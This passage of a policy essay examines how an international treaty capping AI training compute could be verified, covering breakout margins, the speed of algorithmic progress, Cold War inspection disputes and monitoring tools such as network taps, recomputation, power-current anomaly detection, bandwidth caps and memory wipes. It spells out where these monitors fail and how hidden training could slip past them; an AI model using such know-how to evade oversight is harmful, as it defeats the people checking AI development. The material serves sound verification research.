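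*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from MIRI, is much more detailed. Its compute limits would achieve little if a cheat could use any number of chips, so it also confines clusters above 16 H100s to declared sites. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, work on the same job or exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second.

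Parties would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared sites. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The agreement's council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, could also cap yearly chip production so that no party could stockpile hardware for rapid AI development after withdrawing.

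A cheat who stays within the chip limit has 16 chips. MIRI assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier calculations. Even at that speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years, and one of 10^26 FLOP would take 200 years unless the cheat linked many small sites.

The draft is weaker against further training of an existing model. At the same speed, 16 chips reach the 10^23 limit in 73 days. For these smaller runs, the chip rule extends the warning from hours to a couple of months, not years.

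It is weaker still against a government that breaks the agreement openly. MIRI would let existing chips keep running in the declared data centres, so a government that expelled the inspectors would still have all of its chips. With 100,000 of them, it could finish a 10^26 run in about a month. The draft acknowledges this objection. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI. MIRI prefers to keep the chips and is optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would be enough. Gathering the chips in known places also makes them easier to disable. The Iran deal relied less on enforcement, because the surplus centrifuges stood idle and most of the uranium was abroad.

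MIRI also assumes that nobody has trained a dangerous model before the agreement starts. It writes that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive checks.

### How fast the margin shrinks

Both designs set a margin based on the algorithms available at the time. MIRI uses the common estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that, at this rate, training that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. A three-year margin would shrink to one year after the first year and to four months after the second.

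The true rate may well be higher, and nobody knows it precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling cost of running models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same capability with progressively less training compute and finds a median of about tenfold. But individual results range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

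Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives tenfold as its best guess, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and finds 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how one averages the data. It forecasts about twentyfold for the following year, with even wider uncertainty.

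The table applies four of these rates to a three-year margin. The last column assumes that the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP and that a party is initially allowed 2,600 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, those chips would take three years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Margin after one year | Margin after two years | Chips allowed after two years if the margin is to stay at three years |
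|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 18 months | 9 months | 650 |
| 3-fold | 12 months | 4 months | 290 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 11 days | 26 |
| 20-fold | 1.8 months | 3 days | 6 |

The table is too pessimistic in treating the whole margin as training time. A cheat would also spend months hiring people, getting chips and running experiments, and a better algorithm doesn't shorten all of that in proportion. The twentyfold rate is probably too high as well, because it describes how quickly developers catch up with something that already exists, when they can often train on a stronger model's outputs. Whoever builds the first dangerous model has no such model to copy, but once it has been built, the twentyfold rate applies to everyone else.

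Algorithms might improve more slowly under a limit on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the move to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes bring larger gains as training runs grow. If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from building bigger models.

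Epoch AI finds this plausible but not conclusive. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23. Better training data probably also explains a large part of the gains, since models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. The margin would therefore probably shrink more slowly under a cap, but there is little reason to think it would stop shrinking.

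A larger starting margin adds relatively little time. If progress is threefold a year, a three-year margin falls to one year after one year, a nine-year margin after two and a 27-year margin after three. Each extra year of safety therefore requires initial limits three times as strict. The September proposal plans for three years to be sure of one. That cushion can absorb a threefold error in the estimate or a year of threefold progress, but not both.

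### What the speed-up at Anthropic adds

All these rates come from a period when people did most of the research. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether that had changed at Anthropic. It studied internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

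The factor of two is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The assessors did say they saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which Mowshowitz (2026) found unsurprising in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

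For breakout time, the speed of algorithmic progress matters more than the overall speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If the extra speed all comes from software, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as normal, perhaps 2.5 to three times. If they normally improve threefold a year, they would now improve 16- to 27-fold (3^2.5 to 3^3). A year at that rate would cut a three-year margin to between six and ten weeks.

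That is the pace of a company with enormous computing resources and no treaty. Under an agreement the same AI assistance would achieve less, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by ten. In this model, a team with ten times the labour and a tenth of the chips would progress as fast as before. Likewise, a permitted AI model that doubles researchers' output would cancel out a halving of their chips, which is the kind of trade the September proposal describes. In practice, the cut in chips would slow progress more than this, since the AI assistants also need chips to run.

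The speed-up is a bigger problem for the timing of an agreement. MIRI finished its draft in November 2025 and wanted to halt development before AI could automate research. A year later, AI was doing enough of that research to change the pace of work at one leading company. An agreement that starts from today's models would have to limit chips much more strictly than the draft does. The alternative is to go back to older models.

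### Tightening the limits

The limits would not have to stay where they started. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the FLOP thresholds or the permitted cluster size at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and any member could veto approval. The September proposal also allows for tightening. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority might order the destruction of the strongest permitted model and move everyone back to the previous one.

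Both plans also ban research into better algorithms, which would address the source of the problem. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. But Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, said in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that verifying a research ban looked pretty hard, and he called it one of the plan's weak points.

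A single discovery could shrink the margin faster than the procedure could restore it. By one estimate that MIRI quotes, the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would immediately reduce a three-year margin to five months. The technical body could lower the threshold the same day, but the draft allows 120 days for the first round-up of chips, and a second might take just as long.

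Even if progress is steady, keeping pace with a threefold yearly fall would mean cutting the limit from 16 H100 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. MIRI concedes that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on this trend, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. The limit was eight chips in Scher's talk in August 2025 and 16 in the draft published that November, which noted that it might have to come down to eight again. At threefold a year, that halving would offset less than eight months of progress.

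Each cut also has a price. Owners would give up chips that they had bought legally, and customers would lose models that they had come to rely on. Scher compares the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The market for them was worth around $10 billion when governments agreed to act, whereas the shares of Nvidia alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. (That sets the size of a market against the value of a company. Scher's own adjusted guess is that the AI industry is something like 30 times larger.)

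MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as evidence that governments will accept limits below what they already have. The naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships under the treaty, but they agreed to do so in a single bargain. Iran received relief from sanctions in exchange for limits on its nuclear program, and the main limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years. AI limits would have to get stricter every year, quite possibly without governments getting anything new in return. Either the United States or China could stop the tightening by withholding its approval for 30 days.

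## The case against a fixed numerical deadline

Both approaches so far need someone to say how much compute is dangerous and how long a cheater would take to reach that amount. Critics make two independent arguments against them. The first is that inspectors have nothing stable to count in AI. The second is that even good measurements wouldn't settle how much checking is enough, because that is a political judgment.

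### What inspectors would count

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports the idea of an "IAEA for AI", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also pointed to the agency as a model. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear experience. But AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls policy built on the comparison "conceptually flawed", especially because AI is a general-purpose technology. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

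Civilian uses don't by themselves rule out a deadline, since uranium has them too. The more serious problem is that a deadline needs a triggering amount and a starting time. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kg and the time is counted from the day it left storage. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so nothing goes missing to mark the starting time. A thief also needs only one copy, so the number of copies can't serve as the triggering amount.

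Arms controllers first faced this problem in biology. In *Verification and advanced co-operative security* (2002), Gallagher, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, points out that a laboratory can quickly grow large amounts of a dangerous germ from a small sample. Limits on quantity therefore can't separate legitimate from illegitimate work. Gallagher concludes that inspectors would need expert judgment about "who is doing what, why and how".

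Compute can be measured, but no fixed threshold for dangerous training stays accurate for long, because the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold a year. Capability can also rise after training. *Proving the Negative* (Mark Daley, 2026) gives the example of reasoning models, which can gain new abilities without further training when they spend more compute on each question. Suppose a developer finishes a permitted run in March, and in September somebody finds that the model becomes dangerous when given a hundred times the usual computing time. The developer broke no training rule in either month, so inspectors have no breach from which to start the deadline.

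In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage supports the nuclear model but doubts that anyone can name the right deadline. Brundage thinks chip supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is only one TSMC (the leading maker of advanced chips) and one ASML (which makes the machines TSMC needs). But Brundage also says that nobody yet knows the breakout time for AI, which might be months, or only seconds if one small change were enough. For example, Brundage thinks inspectors might miss a company switching off a safety feature that was slowing its attempt to automate AI research, since doing so might use hardly any compute.

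These objections are weaker for large training runs. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Inspectors can tell when a run breached a compute limit even if the limit was set at the wrong level.

### Three inspections or seven

The political argument starts from a dispute in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that each figure was a judgment about how much doubt a government should accept, and that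 neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Nobody could have used seismology to choose between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose a country has 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors pick which ones to visit at random. If one of them is a bomb test, three visits have a 6% chance of finding it and seven have a 14% chance. If ten are bomb tests, the chance of catching at least one is 50% with three visits and 81% with seven. Someone who fears a single secret test would consider both numbers far too low, while someone who worries only about a long series might accept either.

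Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, have a formula for how much detection an agreement needs. Without the discount that they apply to later gains, an agreement can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the agreement creates, all of which could go to the tempted state as a reward for complying. G is what that state would gain from having the weapon instead of getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation.

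The table uses invented values, a period of one month and a cost of 1.

| Situation | Chance that cheating succeeds each month (λ) | Benefit of the agreement (S) | Gain from cheating (G) | Detection chance needed each month (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 10 | 30 | 11% |
| Cheating works faster | 20% | 10 | 30 | 38% |
| The weapon matters more | 10% | 10 | 60 | 44% |
| The agreement is worth more | 10% | 20 | 30 | None |

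Engineers can help estimate how fast cheating works. But the benefit of the agreement and the gain from cheating depend on what governments want and fear. In this example, the required chance of detection ranges from zero to 44% depending on those two values. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, similarly says that judging whether a treaty is verifiable depends on assumptions about motives, the military use of cheating and possible responses.

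The American standard for verifying arms control has changed with politics. According to Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019), the strategists who shaped arms control in the 1960s wanted "adequate" verification, which would deter or detect militarily significant violations before they damaged national security. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which had to be nearly foolproof, on the grounds that even low-level cheating might help the Soviets. Satellites had greatly improved monitoring in the meantime, so poorer instruments can't explain the stricter standard. Some officials demanded on-site inspections because they were confident that Moscow would refuse.

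*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) follows the test-ban dispute to its end under Reagan. His administration announced that a full ban was not an American priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily, so by then no number of inspections would have been enough to win its support.

### What else inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman put less weight on domestic politics. They think hawks can block agreements only because inspections reveal so much that each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks. This account doesn't easily explain the Reagan announcement, but they have good evidence that secrecy matters. In 1951 the CIA wrote that more frequent and thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons, but would also expose more American secrets. A short detection deadline usually means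 frequent checks, so it also exposes more secrets.

Iraq is an extreme example of this trade-off. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. The same office protected his life, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these places, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had not put Saddam at risk.

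Daley expects that, for AI, the data that shows compliance will also reveal secrets. To check that a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what work they are doing. The answers would also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of simple statements that a laboratory stayed within the rules could reveal the timing of its experiments, if an analyst compared them with power use, hiring and satellite pictures. The laboratory must also allow for the possibility that a rival will store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

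In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always make a deal if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, even where the cheat could arm quickly and the other side could respond only slowly. The other side would learn of the cheating at once and respond as slowly as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. So a negative deadline need not make an agreement worthless, contrary to the strict time-to-harm view. But this depends on very fast detection. If detection came months late, a government that had paused its own AI work would have lost those months.

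### How doubt raises the standard

Daley's central claim is that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it hands over. Less data leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis restores some of the lost ability to detect violations, but it also reveals more secrets from the same data, so it can make agreement harder.

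The Cold War dispute over telemetry, the radio data that a missile sends back during a test flight, went through this cycle at least once. *Technology and politics*, a book chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that the same signals helped the United States measure a missile's lifting power, which the SALT II treaty limited, and estimate its accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The Soviet Union began encrypting the signals in the mid-1970s, after its spies learned how well American satellites could intercept them. SALT II then allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, but did not clearly define when it did. In January 1984 President Reagan included Soviet encryption in a list of alleged treaty violations.

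But this loop doesn't always prevent an agreement. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 but similar talks succeeded a few years later, which Coe and Vaynman attribute largely to better satellites that could count missile silos without anyone's permission. In the 1980s the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors roaming its own factories. It settled for access to one Soviet production plant and a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both countries signed the treaty, although American officials knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations.

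Cryptography may be the AI counterpart of that sensor. Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct without showing the data. The United States and China could use them to check each other's compliance without handing over secrets. Daley wants something similar, called filterability, which would let the inspected party verify what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secret information in six narrow tasks. As Daley says, it is still conjecture that this would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

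Fear of the worst case can also make the standard stricter. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, which governments find harder as the possible consequences grow. Fear of a Soviet first strike never really left American planning, and fears of rogue superintelligence or of a rival crossing a key threshold first play a similar role now. If negotiators took Brundage's "seconds" as the breakout time for every AI activity, no monitoring system could meet the standard.

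Panda and McKeon also call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". Several Cold War treaties, for example, protected each side's "national technical means" of verification, such as satellites, but none defined the phrase, according to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*. The vagueness spared negotiators a long argument and let them add new technology, but it left each side free to decide which methods it would tolerate. An AI treaty would need to define, for instance, when training at several sites counts as one run. Otherwise, two inspectors with the same 30-day deadline could start counting on different dates.

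### Where a stated goal is still possible

Together these arguments show that no single deadline suits every AI event. Thirty days might be fast enough for a slow training run and useless for a stolen model, and governments that value an agreement differently wouldn't choose the same figure even for the same event. The arguments are much weaker against setting a goal for a particular rule at a particular kind of site.

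The IAEA's figures were also provisional, and critics have disputed them for decades. The agency could still use them to work out how often to visit a plant and how many cans to measure. Without figures, an agency would struggle to decide how many inspectors to hire, and outsiders would struggle to say when it had failed. The IAEA later dropped its uniform timetable but kept setting targets, separately for each state.

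American arms controllers used a goal with no number in it. Paul Nitze, who negotiated the missile ban of the 1980s, said that the United States should detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Secretary of State James Baker later added a point about patterns of small violations, and New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* describes the combined standard as the closest thing to an official test. The test doesn't demand complete certainty, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*. It is essentially the time-to-harm inequality in words, and negotiators have to supply the figures for each treaty. SIPRI likewise concluded that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough and that states have to negotiate one for each agreement.

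Who sets the goal also matters. Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks civilian activity inside a country, whereas the parties to an arms-control treaty judge each other. The published timeliness goals belong to the first kind, so a US–China agreement couldn't simply copy them. Setting a deadline would be easier for a national regulator, which could put it in a company's licence and change it without asking a rival government. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is the more urgent task.

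Daley doesn't reject deadlines either. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. He asks how large an undeclared run monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. If they discover such a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, he writes, the system "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants chips that report during training, a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start with measures such as extra inspections.

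That implies a deadline tied to the length of the run instead of a fixed number of days. If the rule required detection by the halfway point, monitors would have about 14 days to detect the 29-day run calculated earlier, and three days if the same run used the fastest chips in that comparison. Negotiators wouldn't need to rewrite the rule each time chips got faster, but they would still need to agree on which runs it covered. It would not help with a model that became dangerous after a permitted run.

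Setting a fixed figure is politically risky because opponents can always ask for a stricter one, as the argument over three or seven inspections showed. Daley proposes that both countries test monitoring systems together before their positions harden, using agreed assumptions about how a country might cheat and publishing the ranges of uncertainty. Anyone who then wanted more access would have to support the demand with evidence from the tests. A group of scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban, so he proposes short rounds of testing for AI, which could begin unofficially. He concedes that the results will reassure nobody if the two governments don't trust the people who run the tests.

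## How soon can a forbidden training run in a known data centre be noticed?

A deadline at the halfway point of a training run is useful only if monitors can meet it. In a data centre whose owner has declared its chips, monitoring equipment, most of which is still being designed, might raise an alarm within seconds or take several days, depending on what the monitor has to check. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), the tools aren't ready to deploy, so a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the owners could switch the data centres back on.

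Monitors have to confirm that the computing they can see is what the operator claims and that the chips aren't also doing hidden work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on AI development needs both checks. Random sampling can expose false claims quickly, but ruling out hidden work is much harder.

### Snapshots and random samples

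The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a sampling scheme in 2023. Firmware, the software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove how it produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could gather a large stock of chips hidden from inspectors.

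Inspectors could check a small random sample of chips, because a large run leaves snapshots on many of them. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the operator uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors would need to sample only 22 chips for a 90% chance of picking at least one that took part. If the run used only 1,000 chips, they would need about 230. The same reasoning applies to the cans of plutonium, except that a forbidden training run leaves evidence on far more items than a plutonium theft does.

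Most of the delay in such a scheme comes from the gap between visits. If visits were monthly, 100,000 of the older chips could perform about 10^26 FLOP between one visit and the next, and the inspectors would still have to compare the snapshots with the developer's records. Weekly visits would cut the wait to seven days at most, and checking 230 chips isn't a huge job. But the inspectors would have to trust firmware on chips that belong to the party they suspect.

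### Recording the traffic and running it again

Newer designs put the monitoring equipment outside the chip. The most detailed is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI published partly so that specialists would point out mistakes. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which the operator and the monitor are rival governments with the best hackers in the world, the operator may be cheating, and the monitor may be trying to steal secrets. The equipment has to fit existing data centres, be installed within weeks or months, and cost less than 10% (ideally less than 1%) of what the hardware it monitors costs.

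The system works in five steps. The delays given here are rough estimates, since the draft describes a design and not a working installation.

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, copy the data that passes between servers. They do this as the data goes by, so the step adds no delay worth counting.
2. The tap condenses each record into a hash, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone altered the record. The monitor receives the signed hash, probably within seconds, while the operator keeps the record itself and can no longer swap in another version. If a tap stops working, the hashes stop arriving and the monitor knows at once.
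3. The monitor picks hashes at random and asks the operator for the records behind them. If it does this once an hour, the step adds up to an hour, and if it does it once a day, up to a day.
4. The operator loads the chosen records into a sealed set of computers, which do the same work again and compare the results. Only an answer in an agreed format comes out, so the monitor doesn't see the weights or the customers' messages. Repeating a chatbot's reply takes seconds or minutes, but repeating a stretch of training can take days.
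5. If the results don't match, people investigate. They might recognise a known software fault within hours, whereas a disputed case could drag on for weeks.

Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from cheating, a mistake in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and wants both sides to learn the usual false alarms in trials before the system goes live.

Sampling adds little delay even if the monitor checks very few records. If it checks a random fraction f of them, the formula used earlier for daily chances of detection gives a 90% chance of catching at least one false record once the operator has produced about 2.3/f false records. If the monitor checks one record in a million, that means 2.3 million false records. A big forbidden run that produced 1,000 a second would produce that many in 38 minutes. If recomputation exposed only half of the false records in the sample,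 the wait would double to 76 minutes, which is still very short compared with the run.

Cankaya's argument about deterrence rests on the same arithmetic. A government that wants to cheat secretly has to escape notice every time, while the monitor needs to catch it only once. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. (That doesn't help against a government that no longer cares whether anyone notices.)

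Rerunning the work takes longer if the agreement permits some training and the monitor has to check it. An ordinary reply from a chatbot depends on the model and a small amount of text, so a few chips can reproduce it. A piece of a training run may involve every chip in the building at once. If the trusted computers use chips of the same speed,

time to rerun = length of the piece × chips in the original run ÷ trusted chips

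An hour of training on 100,000 chips would take 1,000 trusted chips 100 hours to repeat, or just over four days, which would fit within a 14-day deadline but not a three-day one. A minute of training would take only 100 minutes. But the rerun has to start from a copy of the model saved at the start of the period being repeated. For a model with a trillion weights, each copy takes up more than 10 TB, because the training software stores several extra numbers for each weight. Saving a copy every hour would fill at least 240 TB a day, and saving one every minute would fill at least 14,000 TB a day. The operator could delete the copies once the monitor had chosen its sample, so faster sampling would also reduce the storage needed.

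Rerunning a computation doesn't always give the same output, even when nobody has cheated. Chips round numbers off, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, which occasionally makes a model produce a different word. Monitors can require software that fixes the order, which slows the computation somewhat, or they can tolerate small differences. The tolerance then has to be tight enough that a different model would fail the test.

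Cryptographic proofs may eventually replace the rerun. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular response came from a particular model. (Inference means running a finished model.) The provider commits to a model, then produces a mathematical proof for each response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Cankaya treats them as a second option, to be used if they mature.

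Proofs of this kind have taken a lot of computing to produce, but proving only a random sample of responses reduces the burden. If a proof took a million times as much computing as the response itself, a data centre that set aside 0.1% of its capacity for proofs could still prove one response in a billion. At 1,000 false responses a second, a monitor with that sampling rate would need about 27 days to reach a 90% chance of detection, which is too slow for many of the runs considered so far. If proofs took a hundredth as much computing, the wait would fall to about six hours. Even a perfect proof covers only one response, so a monitor could not use it to check what else the chips were doing.

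### Looking for work outside the records

The quickest published check for unseen work measures electric current. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing to a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, while it was idle, running a model or training one. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the recordings of the GPU idle or running a model, so that anything unlike them would be flagged. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise in five ways. Running continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

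The same monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the rate held for each of 100,000 chips, the data centre would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, too many to investigate individually. A monitor could instead wait for many sensors to go off together, as they would during a large training run. If each false alarm lasted 10 seconds and the alarms were independent, only about 30 would be active at any moment, and a run on 1,000 chips would stand out.

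Alarms from different sensors probably wouldn't be independent, because a software update could change the current on every chip in the building at once and set off all the sensors. The method also needs an accurate recording of permitted work to compare against. When Kimpson left the idle periods out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which made the problem obvious. A corrupted recording was worse, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chip was doing while they made the recording.

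Other measures try to make forbidden training impractical even if no one detects it. Plan A, an international deal proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in July 2026, relies heavily on them. It is set out as a scenario in which the United States and China reach agreement in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. In the first stage, monitored data centres would run only approved models. Their owners would remove the fast cables between racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), and inspectors would limit the speed of the remaining connections. Taps and recomputation would check the traffic, and the operator would periodically wipe the servers' memory.

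Limits on connection speed work because ordinary training requires much more communication than inference. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging weight updates. For a model with a trillion weights, one full update is about 1 TB at one byte per weight, which would take 116 days to send over a connection limited to 100 KB per second. The same connection could still carry about 17,000 words of text per second. A tap would register traffic above the limit almost immediately. Training methods that need less communication weaken this protection, so the limit would need regular review.

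Images and video contain far more data than text, so a limit that barely affects a text chatbot could be unworkable for a company that sells video generation. Raising the limit to 10 MB per second to allow for images and video would cut the time for the 1 TB update from 116 days to 28 hours. Inspectors might therefore have to set different limits for different services.

### How often can a server forget everything?

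Wiping a server's memory limits how much unapproved work the server can accumulate. A 3 GB file takes 8 hours and 20 minutes to arrive at 100 KB per second. If the operator had to wipe the server every five minutes, only 30 MB, or 1% of the file, would arrive before each wipe. The operator would then reload the approved model through a faster connection that the monitor controlled.

The difficulty is to prove that the wipe was complete. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method that the engineering firm tested on several kinds of hardware. The operator fills the memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the monitor chooses. The monitor then asks for the numbers at random locations and gives the server about a millisecond to answer. A server that had kept something else in that space would have to recalculate the missing number, and the method makes this slow by making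 each number depend on others:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here L(n) is the number for location n, H is a hash function, and p₁ to pₖ are the locations whose numbers the server must already have. The test is secure if the server can't calculate enough hashes within the time limit to recreate a missing number. In Amodo's trial, the processor could calculate 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, and the firm designed the chain of numbers so that recreating a missing number would take at least 65,536 hashes.

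The same technique can check memory without a full wipe. While a server runs an approved model, the operator can fill the unused memory with these numbers, and the monitor can test random locations for anything other than the declared model or the agreed filler. The replies take a fraction of a second, so the monitor could repeat the test all day.

A full wipe takes much longer. Amodo estimates about 24 hours for a GB200, a recent Nvidia system, nearly all of it spent writing to disk. The firm reached this figure by filling a single 1 TB drive in about 95 minutes and scaling up to 15 TB of storage, assuming that drives are written one at a time. Commentators have instead described the result as a test in which a rack took 24 hours and over 100 TB remained unwiped. Amodo expects that a stripped-down operating system would leave less than 1 GiB that can't be wiped, too little to hold the 3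 GB file. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, its program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of working memory and the whole of the attached disk.

Amodo estimates that wiping a GB200 tray (one shelf of a rack) without disks would take 43 minutes. One way to avoid wiping the disks is to keep them outside the racks and reload only approved models after each wipe. Amodo is studying that arrangement, and also plans to try writing to all the drives in parallel and wiping only part of the system each time. If 15 drives of 1 TB each could be written in parallel, all at the speed of the one Amodo tested, wiping them would take 95 minutes.

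Servers that take even 43 minutes to wipe cannot be wiped every five minutes. For the 3 GB file, the operator could wipe them every eight hours, because the file takes longer than that to arrive. The servers would then spend about 9% of their time on wiping, or 18% with a wipe every four hours. That is a lot of lost server time, but perhaps tolerable in an emergency. With a speed limit of 10 MB per second, the same file would arrive in five minutes, and the 43-minute wipe would be far too slow. The speed limit on the cables therefore matters at least as much as the speed of the wipe.

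All of these figures come from small trials. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends that a separate team attack the systems, control the test plan and be required to publish failures as well as successes. Until that happens in a real data centre, it is hard to know which of these delays to rely on.

### Audited disclosures every two weeks

AI companies could start with a much simpler measure, proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Each company would regularly publish how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Company staff would log every job, including its chip-hours, its chip type and who started it, then separate work that makes AI more capable from everything else. In the proposal's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for serving customers.

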